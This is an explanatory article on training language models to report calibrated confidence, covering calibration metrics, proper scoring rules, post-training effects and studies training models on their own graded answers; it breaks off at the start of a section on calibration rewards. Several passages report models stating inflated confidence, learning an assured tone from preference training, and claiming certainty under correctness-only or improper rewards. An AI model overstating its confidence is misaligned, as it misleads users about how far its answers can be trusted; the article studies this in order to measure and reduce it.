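# Training language models to predict their own uncertainty

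## Confidence, correctness and how calibration is measured

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually answers factual questions fluently, whether or not the answers are right. Training it to predict its own uncertainty means adjusting it to indicate how likely each answer is to be right, whether by giving a number such as "80%", hedging with a phrase such as "I think", or declining to answer. Most of this work dates from 2022 or later, but the tools for judging it are older. Glenn Brier proposed one of the standard scores in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

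*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that two models can each be right 90% of the time and still differ greatly in usefulness. If one model gives low confidence to its errors, a user can check that tenth of its answers and rely on the rest. A user of the other model, whose confidence doesn't distinguish errors from correct answers, has to check every answer equally.

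Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being correct. A finished answer is already right or wrong, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes that a predictor with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain about a fixed outcome. The probabilities can be tested over many answers. Of all the answers to which a model assigns 70%, about 70% should be right. Some of the uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the question and some from gaps in what the model has learned, but the standard measures do not separate the two.

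### Where confidence can be read

Researchers read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from agreement among repeated answers, from its internal activity, or from its own words.

Token probabilities come with every model. Before producing a token, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it went on to produce gives the probability of the whole answer:

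$$P(\text{answer}) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root. The result still reflects the wording more than the content. For example, "Paris" and "It is Paris" are equally true but have different probabilities. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) avoids this by asking the model whether its answer is correct, then dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Damani and colleagues found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have typically committed to an answer during those steps, which inflates the probability of the final answer's tokens.

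Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from agreement among samples, which doesn't require access to its probabilities. They ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the most common answer appears. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) uses ten samples per question. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the samples by meaning, so that two phrasings of one answer count together, and then measuring how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Sampling multiplies the compute needed, and it measures consistency rather than correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

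Hidden states are the arrays of numbers that the network computes while predicting the next token. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to predict whether the answer is right. Fitting a probe requires a set of graded answers and the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to their models rarely provide.

Verbalised confidence is confidence that a model writes in its output, as a number or a phrase, and it is the kind an ordinary user sees. It depends a good deal on how the model is asked. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale whose top value, 5, meant "certain". A model's token probabilities can be accurate while its verbalised confidence is poor, or the reverse, so a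 result about one is weak evidence about the other.

### Calibration, discrimination and scoring rules

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. To check it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins of similar confidence and plot the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. On this reliability diagram a calibrated model lies along the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it:

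$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Ten bins is a common choice, and a different number can change the result. A worse defect of ECE is that a model scores zero if it attaches its overall accuracy to every answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) observes. Its confidence then doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

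Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 1 means the confidences perfectly separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and 0.5 means they don't separate them at all. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so adding ten points to every one leaves it unchanged, even if calibration gets much worse.

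The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $q_i$ and the outcome $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - a_i)^2$$

It belongs to a family called proper scoring rules, whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. Suppose an answer has a true probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. The expected score is

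$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-a)^2\bigr] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$\phantom{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(q-a)^2\bigr]} = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the model's stated confidence $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. Stating a confidence above or below $p$ therefore increases the expected penalty.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property, such as the distance $|q-a|$ without the square. With $p = 0.6$, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.48, while reporting 100% gives 0.40, which is better. A model trained on that score would learn to claim certainty whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is proper like the Brier score but has no upper limit. A wrong answer at 100% confidence scores 1 under the Brier score and infinity under the logarithmic score.

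Two models can be equally accurate and equally well calibrated but differ in how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and always gives a confidence of 60%. Model B also gets 60 right, but it gives 90% confidence on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 30% on the other 50, of which it gets 15 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
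|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |

In every bin of both models, confidence equals accuracy, so both have an ECE of zero. Because $q = p$, only the $p(1-p)$ part of the Brier score remains. That is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for Model A. For Model B it is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. To compute Model B's AUROC, we pair each of its 60 right answers with each of its 40 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and ties in 750. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

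Suppose Model B gave confidences of 99% and 39% instead of 90% and 30%. Its ECE would rise to 0.09 and its Brier score to about 0.158, but its AUROC would not change. Anyone who noticed the error could correct it by subtracting nine percentage points from each confidence. Discrimination is harder to add from outside the model. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so adjusting that number can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

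Real confidence signals can also separate correct from incorrect answers fairly well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Damani and colleagues compared several signals on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.36. A linear probe on the same model's hidden states had an ECE of only 0.10 but an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance.

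The Brier score can also mislead as a measure of calibration, because its $p(1-p)$ part depends on the model's accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option questions and compared their Brier scores with 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Five models scored higher, which is worse, but a perfectly calibrated model can do the same. For example, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence scores 0.25. No calibrated model can score above 0.25, so the 0.367 scored by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite indicates miscalibration. A human volunteer with 70.5% accuracy scored 0.105, nearly matching the 0.103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had 82.7% accuracy, because the volunteer was suitably less confident in answers that were wrong.

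### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold lowers the share of questions answered, called coverage, and should also lower the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting error against coverage for every threshold shows how accuracy changes as the system answers fewer questions. With a threshold of 50%, Model B answers half the questions and gets 10% of those wrong. Model A can only answer every question, getting 40% wrong, or answer none.

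*Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) plots the equivalent curve for Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The model was right on 84.4% of all questions. Dropping the 5% with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy on the remainder to 86.0%, and dropping 25% raised it to 92.6%. Counting hedge words in the same models' answers worked much less well than semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.53 against 0.69 across the question sets tested.

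The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the threshold in advance. Xie and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Its confidences clustered near 0 and 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to about 31%. After training that improved calibration, the same change raised the share from under 2% to over 83%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while looking up documents for 58% of questions.

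### What ordinary training does to confidence

A model first goes through pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The training minimises the logarithmic score of each prediction, also called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $y_t$. The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which largely explains why pre-trained models tend to have calibrated token probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that if scaling the model's larger probabilities up or down would lower the loss, further training would make that change, so a well-optimised model should have little of this kind of calibration error left.

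Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on a smaller, selected set of examples, each pairing a prompt with the response the developers want. The model learns to make those responses more probable. The objective does not work against calibration, provided the examples represent the questions the model will later receive.

Preference training instead uses comparisons, in which people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model to these judgements, then train the language model towards responses that it scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model towards what people prefer, so if people prefer an assured tone, the model can learn to use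 one regardless of accuracy.

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, an automatic checker compares the answer with the known solution, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. The reward does not depend on confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the answer most likely to be right. For example, if one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, a model that splits its responses 60 to 40 between them earns 0.52 on average, while a model that always gives the likelier answer earns 0.60 but is still wrong 40% of the time.

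OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known demonstration that post-training can harm calibration. It compares reliability diagrams from before and after post-training, which included RLHF, on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Confidence is taken from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D. The pre-trained model lies close to the diagonal, but the post-trained model departs from it substantially. Post-training hardly changed accuracy, which averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams.

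Two other findings from that period limit what can be concluded from the diagrams. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that temperature scaling, a single adjustment that flattens all the probabilities, largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model's token probabilities on several tasks. Post-training had apparently exaggerated the signal more than it had destroyed it. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence RLHF models stated in words was often better calibrated than their token probabilities, especially when the prompt asked for several candidate answers first. The GPT-4 result concerns token probabilities, so applying it to verbalised confidence requires separate evidence.

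Later comparisons of training methods have had mixed results. Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data by three methods and read confidence from token probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034, DPO 0.117 and reinforcement learning 0.135. They take this as evidence that reward-driven training causes overconfidence. But the model had already been through reinforcement learning and started at 0.163, so both reward-driven methods lowered its ECE, but by less than supervised fine-tuning did. The data also included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so supervised fine-tuning trained the model directly on what was being measured. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* measured agreement among samples on TriviaQA and found worse calibration after reinforcement learning alone and after supervised fine-tuning alone. However,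 a model that had received both was better calibrated than its base version, with an ECE of 0.12 against 0.146.

Damani and colleagues provide a cleaner test of verbalised confidence. They trained a pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA with the correctness reward only. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The model's stated confidence had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. On six other question sets, accuracy barely changed, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The pre-trained model already badly overstated its confidence, and training with this reward did not correct that on HotpotQA and made it worse on the other question sets.

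### Stated confidence in recent models

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts, does publish a calibration error based on stated confidence, but it ranks the models by accuracy.

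Outside researchers mostly find that models' stated confidence is high and varies too little. Wang and colleagues gave a set of mathematics problems to three open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and sampled ten responses per problem. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as the right ones. This clustering also hinders reinforcement learning.

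Larger commercial models vary more. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six companies' flagship models 41 questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90, averaging 98.5, and 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of at least 90, averaging 94.5, and 94.8% of those were right. With irrelevant documents mixed in, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80. That share fell to about half under a provisional regrading, because the original grader had rejected some correct answers for their format. A grader that is too strict makes any model look overconfident, and 41 questions are too few to rank the six models.

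The strongest evidence on the other side is a preregistered study of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026). Across six question sets, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. One of the sets, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, then asks for a guess at their age at death and the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence against a true 9.6%. Within 20 years, they averaged 80.5% against 92.0%. But the five reasoning models were far better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150, and their confidence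 correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48).

Reasoning models can produce finely graded confidence, though LifeEval probably makes this easier than most tasks because the difficulty is visible in the question. A one-year margin is harder than a twenty-year one, whereas in a mathematics problem the model has to detect a flaw in its own working. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow case study in judging an author's age from a text, found that for five of six frontier models, stated confidence either did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong.

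A model often has better information about whether its answers are correct than its stated confidence shows. Before any extra training, Xie and colleagues' Qwen3-4B was poorly calibrated, but confidence read from its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.81. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly argues, from the model's internal activity, that this information is already present after pre-training and that calibration training mainly improves how the model translates it into stated confidence. Temperature scaling cannot make that translation for a user who sees only text, and it cannot separate answers that all carry the same stated number. The model has to learn to state different numbers for different answers, which requires examples of its own successes and failures.

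## Training a model on its own graded answers

The most direct way to produce training examples is to ask the model questions with known answers and grade its replies. Researchers then train the model to predict the grades. Three studies published between 2022 and 2024 established this method. Later researchers have kept the same basic steps but changed how they compute the targets and how often they repeat the training.

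### From graded answers to a probability

The model first answers a few thousand questions. It can give one fixed answer per question by always choosing the most likely next token (greedy decoding), or it can sample several answers to each.

Each answer then needs a grade. A program can compare a short answer with the correct one, or run generated code against tests. Longer answers are harder to grade because they can be worded in more ways, and even "NYC" and "New York City" don't match letter for letter. So researchers often have a second language model check whether the answer means the same thing as the correct one.

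The training target can be the grade of a single answer, 1 or 0, or the share of correct answers among many attempts at the same question. Training adjusts the model's weights to move its prediction closer to the target. Some researchers take the prediction from a value head, a small extra output that turns the network's hidden state into a probability. Others ask the model whether the answer is correct and use the probability of "yes", or train it to write a percentage. Researchers then check how well calibrated the predictions are on graded answers held out from training.

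### Single grades and success rates

Suppose we sample thirty answers from a model to the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Twelve are "Thomas Jefferson", which is right, and the other eighteen are various wrong names, so the success rate is 40%.

If the model predicts its success from the question alone, training on individual 0/1 grades leads to the same prediction as training on the success rate. The usual loss is the logarithmic score, which is proper, so its average is best when the prediction equals the success rate. Twelve labels of 1 and eighteen labels of 0 therefore train the model to predict 0.4, just as a single target of 0.4 would. With only one graded answer per question, the labels are much noisier, and the model has to learn from what similar questions have in common.

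The two targets differ once the model can see the answer it is judging. Single grades label "Thomas Jefferson" 1 and "James Monroe" 0, so the model can learn whether a particular answer is right. The success rate would label both answers 40%, so the model would learn only how often it gets the question right.

A success rate can also mislead if the model later answers differently. If Jefferson is more common than any wrong name, a model that always gives its most likely answer will be right every time, and 40% is far too low. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* credits the researcher Owain Evans with another problem case. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 can pick at random and still be right about three-quarters of the time.

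Training a model to write its confidence as a percentage usually requires targets that are already rates, such as 70%. Suppose a model answers some kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and its training examples have "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones. If the model can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones, it learns to give "100%" a probability of 0.7. A user who sees only the most likely token will then read "100%" every time.

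### Predicting success before answering

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an Anthropic study, tested how well models judge their finished answers and how well they predict, before answering, whether they will be correct. It used four pre-trained models with 800 million to 52 billion weights.

Judging finished answers required no extra training. The researchers showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "true". Most probabilities were near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no examples, but twenty worked examples made them reasonably calibrated. The model was better at telling correct short answers from incorrect ones when it first saw five of its own attempts at the question, though this helped less with code and long mathematical solutions. Larger models judged their own answers better in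 almost every case, even though their mistakes were more plausible.

Predicting success from the question alone required training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, for example, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a value head at the last token of the question and trained the whole model along with it. Because the labels were so noisy, they needed unusually large batches of 7,680 examples. They also tried having the model write its confidence in steps of 10%, hoping it would adapt to new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gain, so they kept the value head.

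The largest model was then tested on four other kinds of problem: arithmetic, filling in a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA), writing Python functions, and school mathematics (GSM8K). A second version was trained on everything except GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia only | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
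| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Discrimination carried over from trivia to every other task, but calibration often did not. On arithmetic, the model trained only on trivia ranked questions very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as that of a model also trained on arithmetic. On LAMBADA, the trivia-trained model gave low confidence to everything and scored 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. These Brier scores slightly overstate the error, because the researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. A model that correctly predicted a 60% success rate would still score 0.16.

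GSM8K is the only task in the table that neither version was trained on. Training on a wider range of tasks raised AUROC there from 0.624 to 0.752, which is good evidence that variety helps. But it also turned a mostly underconfident model into an overconfident one. The improvement in the Brier score means less here, because the model got most of these problems wrong and could score well by stating low confidence throughout.

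The predictions also responded to information in the prompt, although the training had used bare questions. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On GSM8K problems, correct hints raised the model's confidence, incorrect hints raised it less, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

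### Writing confidence as a number

Two months earlier, Lin, Hilton and Evans had trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to write its confidence after each answer (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022). They built CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic problem divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers were written. Some sub-tasks were much harder for GPT-3 than others, and not always the ones people find hard, so it could not do well by imitating human expressions of doubt.

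Lin and colleagues labeled each question with GPT-3's accuracy on the whole sub-task it came from. They measured this accuracy by grading GPT-3's greedy answers to 100 questions per sub-task, which gave about 10,000 examples. They acknowledge that the labels are crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" might get low confidence because GPT-3 usually fails at two-digit multiplication. They therefore stopped training after about 2,700 examples, when matching the sub-task accuracies more closely no longer improved the Brier score on individual training questions.

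For comparison, they trained another copy on single grades and read its confidence from the probability of the word "True" after the answer. Both copies trained on addition and subtraction. One test set contained multiplication and division, and the other contained questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training sub-tasks and 65% on the questions with many answers, so a calibrated model had to raise its confidence well above the levels common in training. The calibration error below is the ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin.

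| Source of confidence | Many answers: Brier | Many answers: calibration error | Multiply and divide: Brier | Multiply and divide: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, trained on sub-task accuracy | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of "True", trained on single grades | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Probability of the answer, no extra training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
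| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that written confidence generalised reasonably well to both sets. The table supports this for the questions with many answers, but not for multiplication and division, where written confidence was the worst of the four on both measures and a fixed number did slightly better. The results also don't show which target is better, because the two trained copies differed in how they expressed confidence as well.

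GPT-3 appeared to write only the exact percentages that had occurred in its training set. When the researchers swapped the sets and trained it on multiplication and division, where few sub-tasks had accuracies above 50%, its calibration error on the questions with many answers rose from 0.164 to 0.407. A training set therefore needs questions that the model nearly always gets right as well as ones it usually gets wrong.

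*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the targets more specific by setting one for each question, based on agreement among the model's repeated answers. The researchers look up how accurate the model tends to be at that level of agreement and use that accuracy as the target for its most common answer. They add a little noise so that the model doesn't memorise a few fixed percentages. Setting separate targets avoids giving an easy question the same target as similar but harder ones, but an error that the model repeats consistently will still get a high target.

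### How much training is enough

CalibratedMath covers only arithmetic, and few people outside Anthropic could train the company's 52-billion-weight model. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of questions and open models, namely Llama 2 in two sizes, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. The models gave greedy answers to about 20,000 questions from 16 existing datasets. The researchers then trained a predictor on one grade per answer, always showing it the answer.

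They compared three predictors. The first, the probe, was a small network that read the last layer of the unchanged model. The second added LoRA (low-rank adaptation) to the probe. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, so the model's internal features could change too. The third, LoRA with a prompt, replaced the small network with a question about whether the answer was correct, and took its confidence from the probabilities of the tokens for yes and no.

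All three methods generally beat untrained methods on MMLU. The probe was good enough when the model chose among four listed options, but LoRA with a prompt was clearly better when the model had to write its own answer. This suggests that much of the useful information in the model's features is in a form that a small probe can't use. Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the untrained methods and worked almost as well as training on 20,000, with more data helping less after about 5,000. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions reduced the average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, but only raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.716.

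The training carried over well to new subjects. The training questions included almost nothing from the social sciences, yet the confidence estimates were about as good there as elsewhere. The training also carried over between question formats, although moving from multiple choice to written answers was harder than the reverse. Still, LoRA with a prompt, trained only on multiple choice, did better on written answers than a probe trained on them. LoRA with a prompt also gave lower confidence than the untrained methods on questions with no known answer.

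Programming was a harder test, since the training set contained no code. On 62 easy programming problems, training raised Mistral 7B's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.85 and cut its ECE from 0.70 to 0.21. For the chat version of Mistral and the smaller Llama 2, AUROC also rose, by more than 0.2, but ECE became slightly worse. The Llama result is weak evidence, because that model solved only two of the 62 problems. Overall, as in Anthropic's results, the models' ability to rank answers carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than their calibration did.

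Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people use the model's confidence scores. They recruited 181 participants, about 20 for each version of the experiment, to answer 60 MMLU questions with help from the chat version of Mistral. Participants who saw the trained confidence scores agreed with the model more often when the scores were high and less often when they were low. Those who saw random scores mostly ignored them. The weakest participants gained the most, but average accuracy changed little. Unlike most chatbot users, participants learned the right answer after each question, so they could quickly find out whether the scores were reliable.

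### Whether the model only learns which topics are hard

A model could do fairly well on many of these tests without judging individual answers, just by learning that it tends to fail at a subject such as organic chemistry and giving low confidence on every question about it. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes a predictor that has learned that a model often errs on history. Such a predictor would report that the model has no knowledge of Lincoln, even if it has some.

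A model could take this shortcut with Lin and colleagues' targets, matching them perfectly by recognising the sub-task. Lin and colleagues tested a simple version of the objection by fitting a statistical model to each question's number of digits, operation and number format. On multiplication and division, its Brier score was 0.177, against 0.127 for a version of GPT-3 trained to state its confidence using one of five words. On the questions with many answers, the two scored almost the same, at 0.297 and 0.290. The version of GPT-3 that wrote its confidence as a number had a clearer lead there, with 0.220. These results rule out three obvious cues, but GPT-3 could have used subtler signs of difficulty.

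Anthropic's researchers compared two models, A and B, with the same design but different pre-training data. If confidence reflected only a question's general difficulty, the models should have been similarly confident on any question. On TriviaQA questions that only A answered correctly, A's average confidence was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, A's was 0.408 and B's was 0.477. The predictions therefore contain some information about each model, but the gaps are only five to seven percentage points. Because each model had trained on its own grades, the gaps could also come from learning which topics it is bad at.

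Kapoor and colleagues' control experiment addresses the objection more directly. They kept every question and its original grade but replaced the model's answers with wrong ones. A grade of 1 might now follow a wrong answer, so the new predictor could learn only which questions tend to have which grade. If the original predictor had relied on topics alone, the change should have made no difference. The new predictor did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but significantly worse than a predictor trained on them using LoRA with a prompt. Topic difficulty therefore explains a good part of the result but not all of it.

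Two later studies support this conclusion. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained predictors on the question alone, the question with the chosen option, and the question with the full response. Adding the chosen option raised accuracy by four percentage points for a predictor trained on one model's answers and by seven for one trained on eight models' answers. The wording of the full response raised accuracy further, since a phrase such as "I believe" is itself a clue. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) holds the topic fixed by comparing different answers to the same question. Across questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the model's hidden states did, but the hidden states still helped to tell right from wrong answers to a single question.

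These results don't show that a model has private knowledge of its own reliability, because it could be checking the answer against what it knows about the subject, and another model could do the same. Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 at predicting whether Llama 2's answers were right. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that Qwen2.5-72B, the stronger of two large models, was the better judge of both models' answers. When the predictors saw only the question, Llama 3 70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted it with 78.2%. This comparison could hardly have revealed an advantage, because Llama 3 gets 78.3% of these questions right, so predicting success every time would do just as well. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) finds that trained confidence follows two different signals, depending on how closely a question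 resembles the training data.

### Outdated grades and missing answer keys

The grades reflect what the model knew when it produced the answers. If its developers later teach it new facts, it may correctly answer questions it used to get wrong without its confidence changing to match. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven open models on factual questions. Accuracy rose in all seven, but six became worse at predicting which questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while its AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, where 0.5 is chance. These models had received no confidence training, so the result shows that fine-tuning weakened the signal they already had.

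The same researchers then tested trained confidence predictors over three rounds of new facts. The AUROC of a predictor trained only after the first round fell from 0.798 to 0.776 and then to 0.754. A predictor retrained on new grades in every round stayed at about 0.80, so outdated grades caused the decline.

Retraining is difficult because a model that has just studied a set of questions gets nearly all of them right, leaving few errors to learn from. After one update, Fu and colleagues' model answered 96.6% of them correctly. They therefore save copies of the model throughout the update and grade each one. The same question then appears first as unknown and later as known, and the predictor has to track the change. This raised AUROC on new questions from 0.603 to 0.770. The complete method, which adds a stage of reinforcement learning, reached 0.809. An existing confidence-training method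 reached 0.810 on the original model, so the extra work is useful only if the model's knowledge is going to change.

Confidence training can change a model's answers, which makes the grades used in training outdated. In the smallest model Fu and colleagues tested, the training cut accuracy from 20% to 6%, though larger models lost no accuracy. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by judging only the answers GPT-3 had given before training. Kapoor and colleagues used one set of weights to answer and another to estimate confidence. They note that using the same weights for both would mean training on labels that keep changing. Reinforcement learning deals with this by grading new answers as training proceeds, and some methods do supervised training on graded answers first to prepare the model for it.

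The need for an answer key is harder to avoid, and even with a key, automatic grading introduces errors. Kapoor and colleagues compared several automatic graders with human graders on five MMLU subjects. Accuracy measured by searching for the correct answer in the model's reply differed from the human figures by 16.8 percentage points on average. With GPT-3.5, the grader they used for their experiments, the average difference was 8.7 points, and with GPT-4 it was 4.5. The true rate of grading mistakes is probably higher, since wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers cancel out in these figures. A model trained on such grades learns how likely the grader is to accept its answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be right.

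A predictor trained on one subject may need only a small set of graded answers to adapt to another. Xiao and colleagues took a predictor trained on MMLU and applied it to TriviaQA. It ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against 0.023. Rescaling its confidence using about 700 graded TriviaQA answers, 5% of the total, reduced the ECE to 0.031.

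Lin and colleagues cite economic forecasts and open scientific problems as reasons for wanting calibrated models, but these questions have no answer key when the model answers them. The model has to learn how confident to be on them from questions that people can already grade. Anthropic's researchers add that their experiments can't distinguish what is true from what people say is true. If an answer key contains a common misconception, this method trains the model to be confident in it.

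## Rewarding accurate confidence in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a correctness reward already grades every new answer the model gives during training. Damani and colleagues use the same grades to score the confidence the model states with each answer. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds one term to the correctness reward. Most later researchers modify RLCR or use it as a baseline.

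### How RLCR scores an answer

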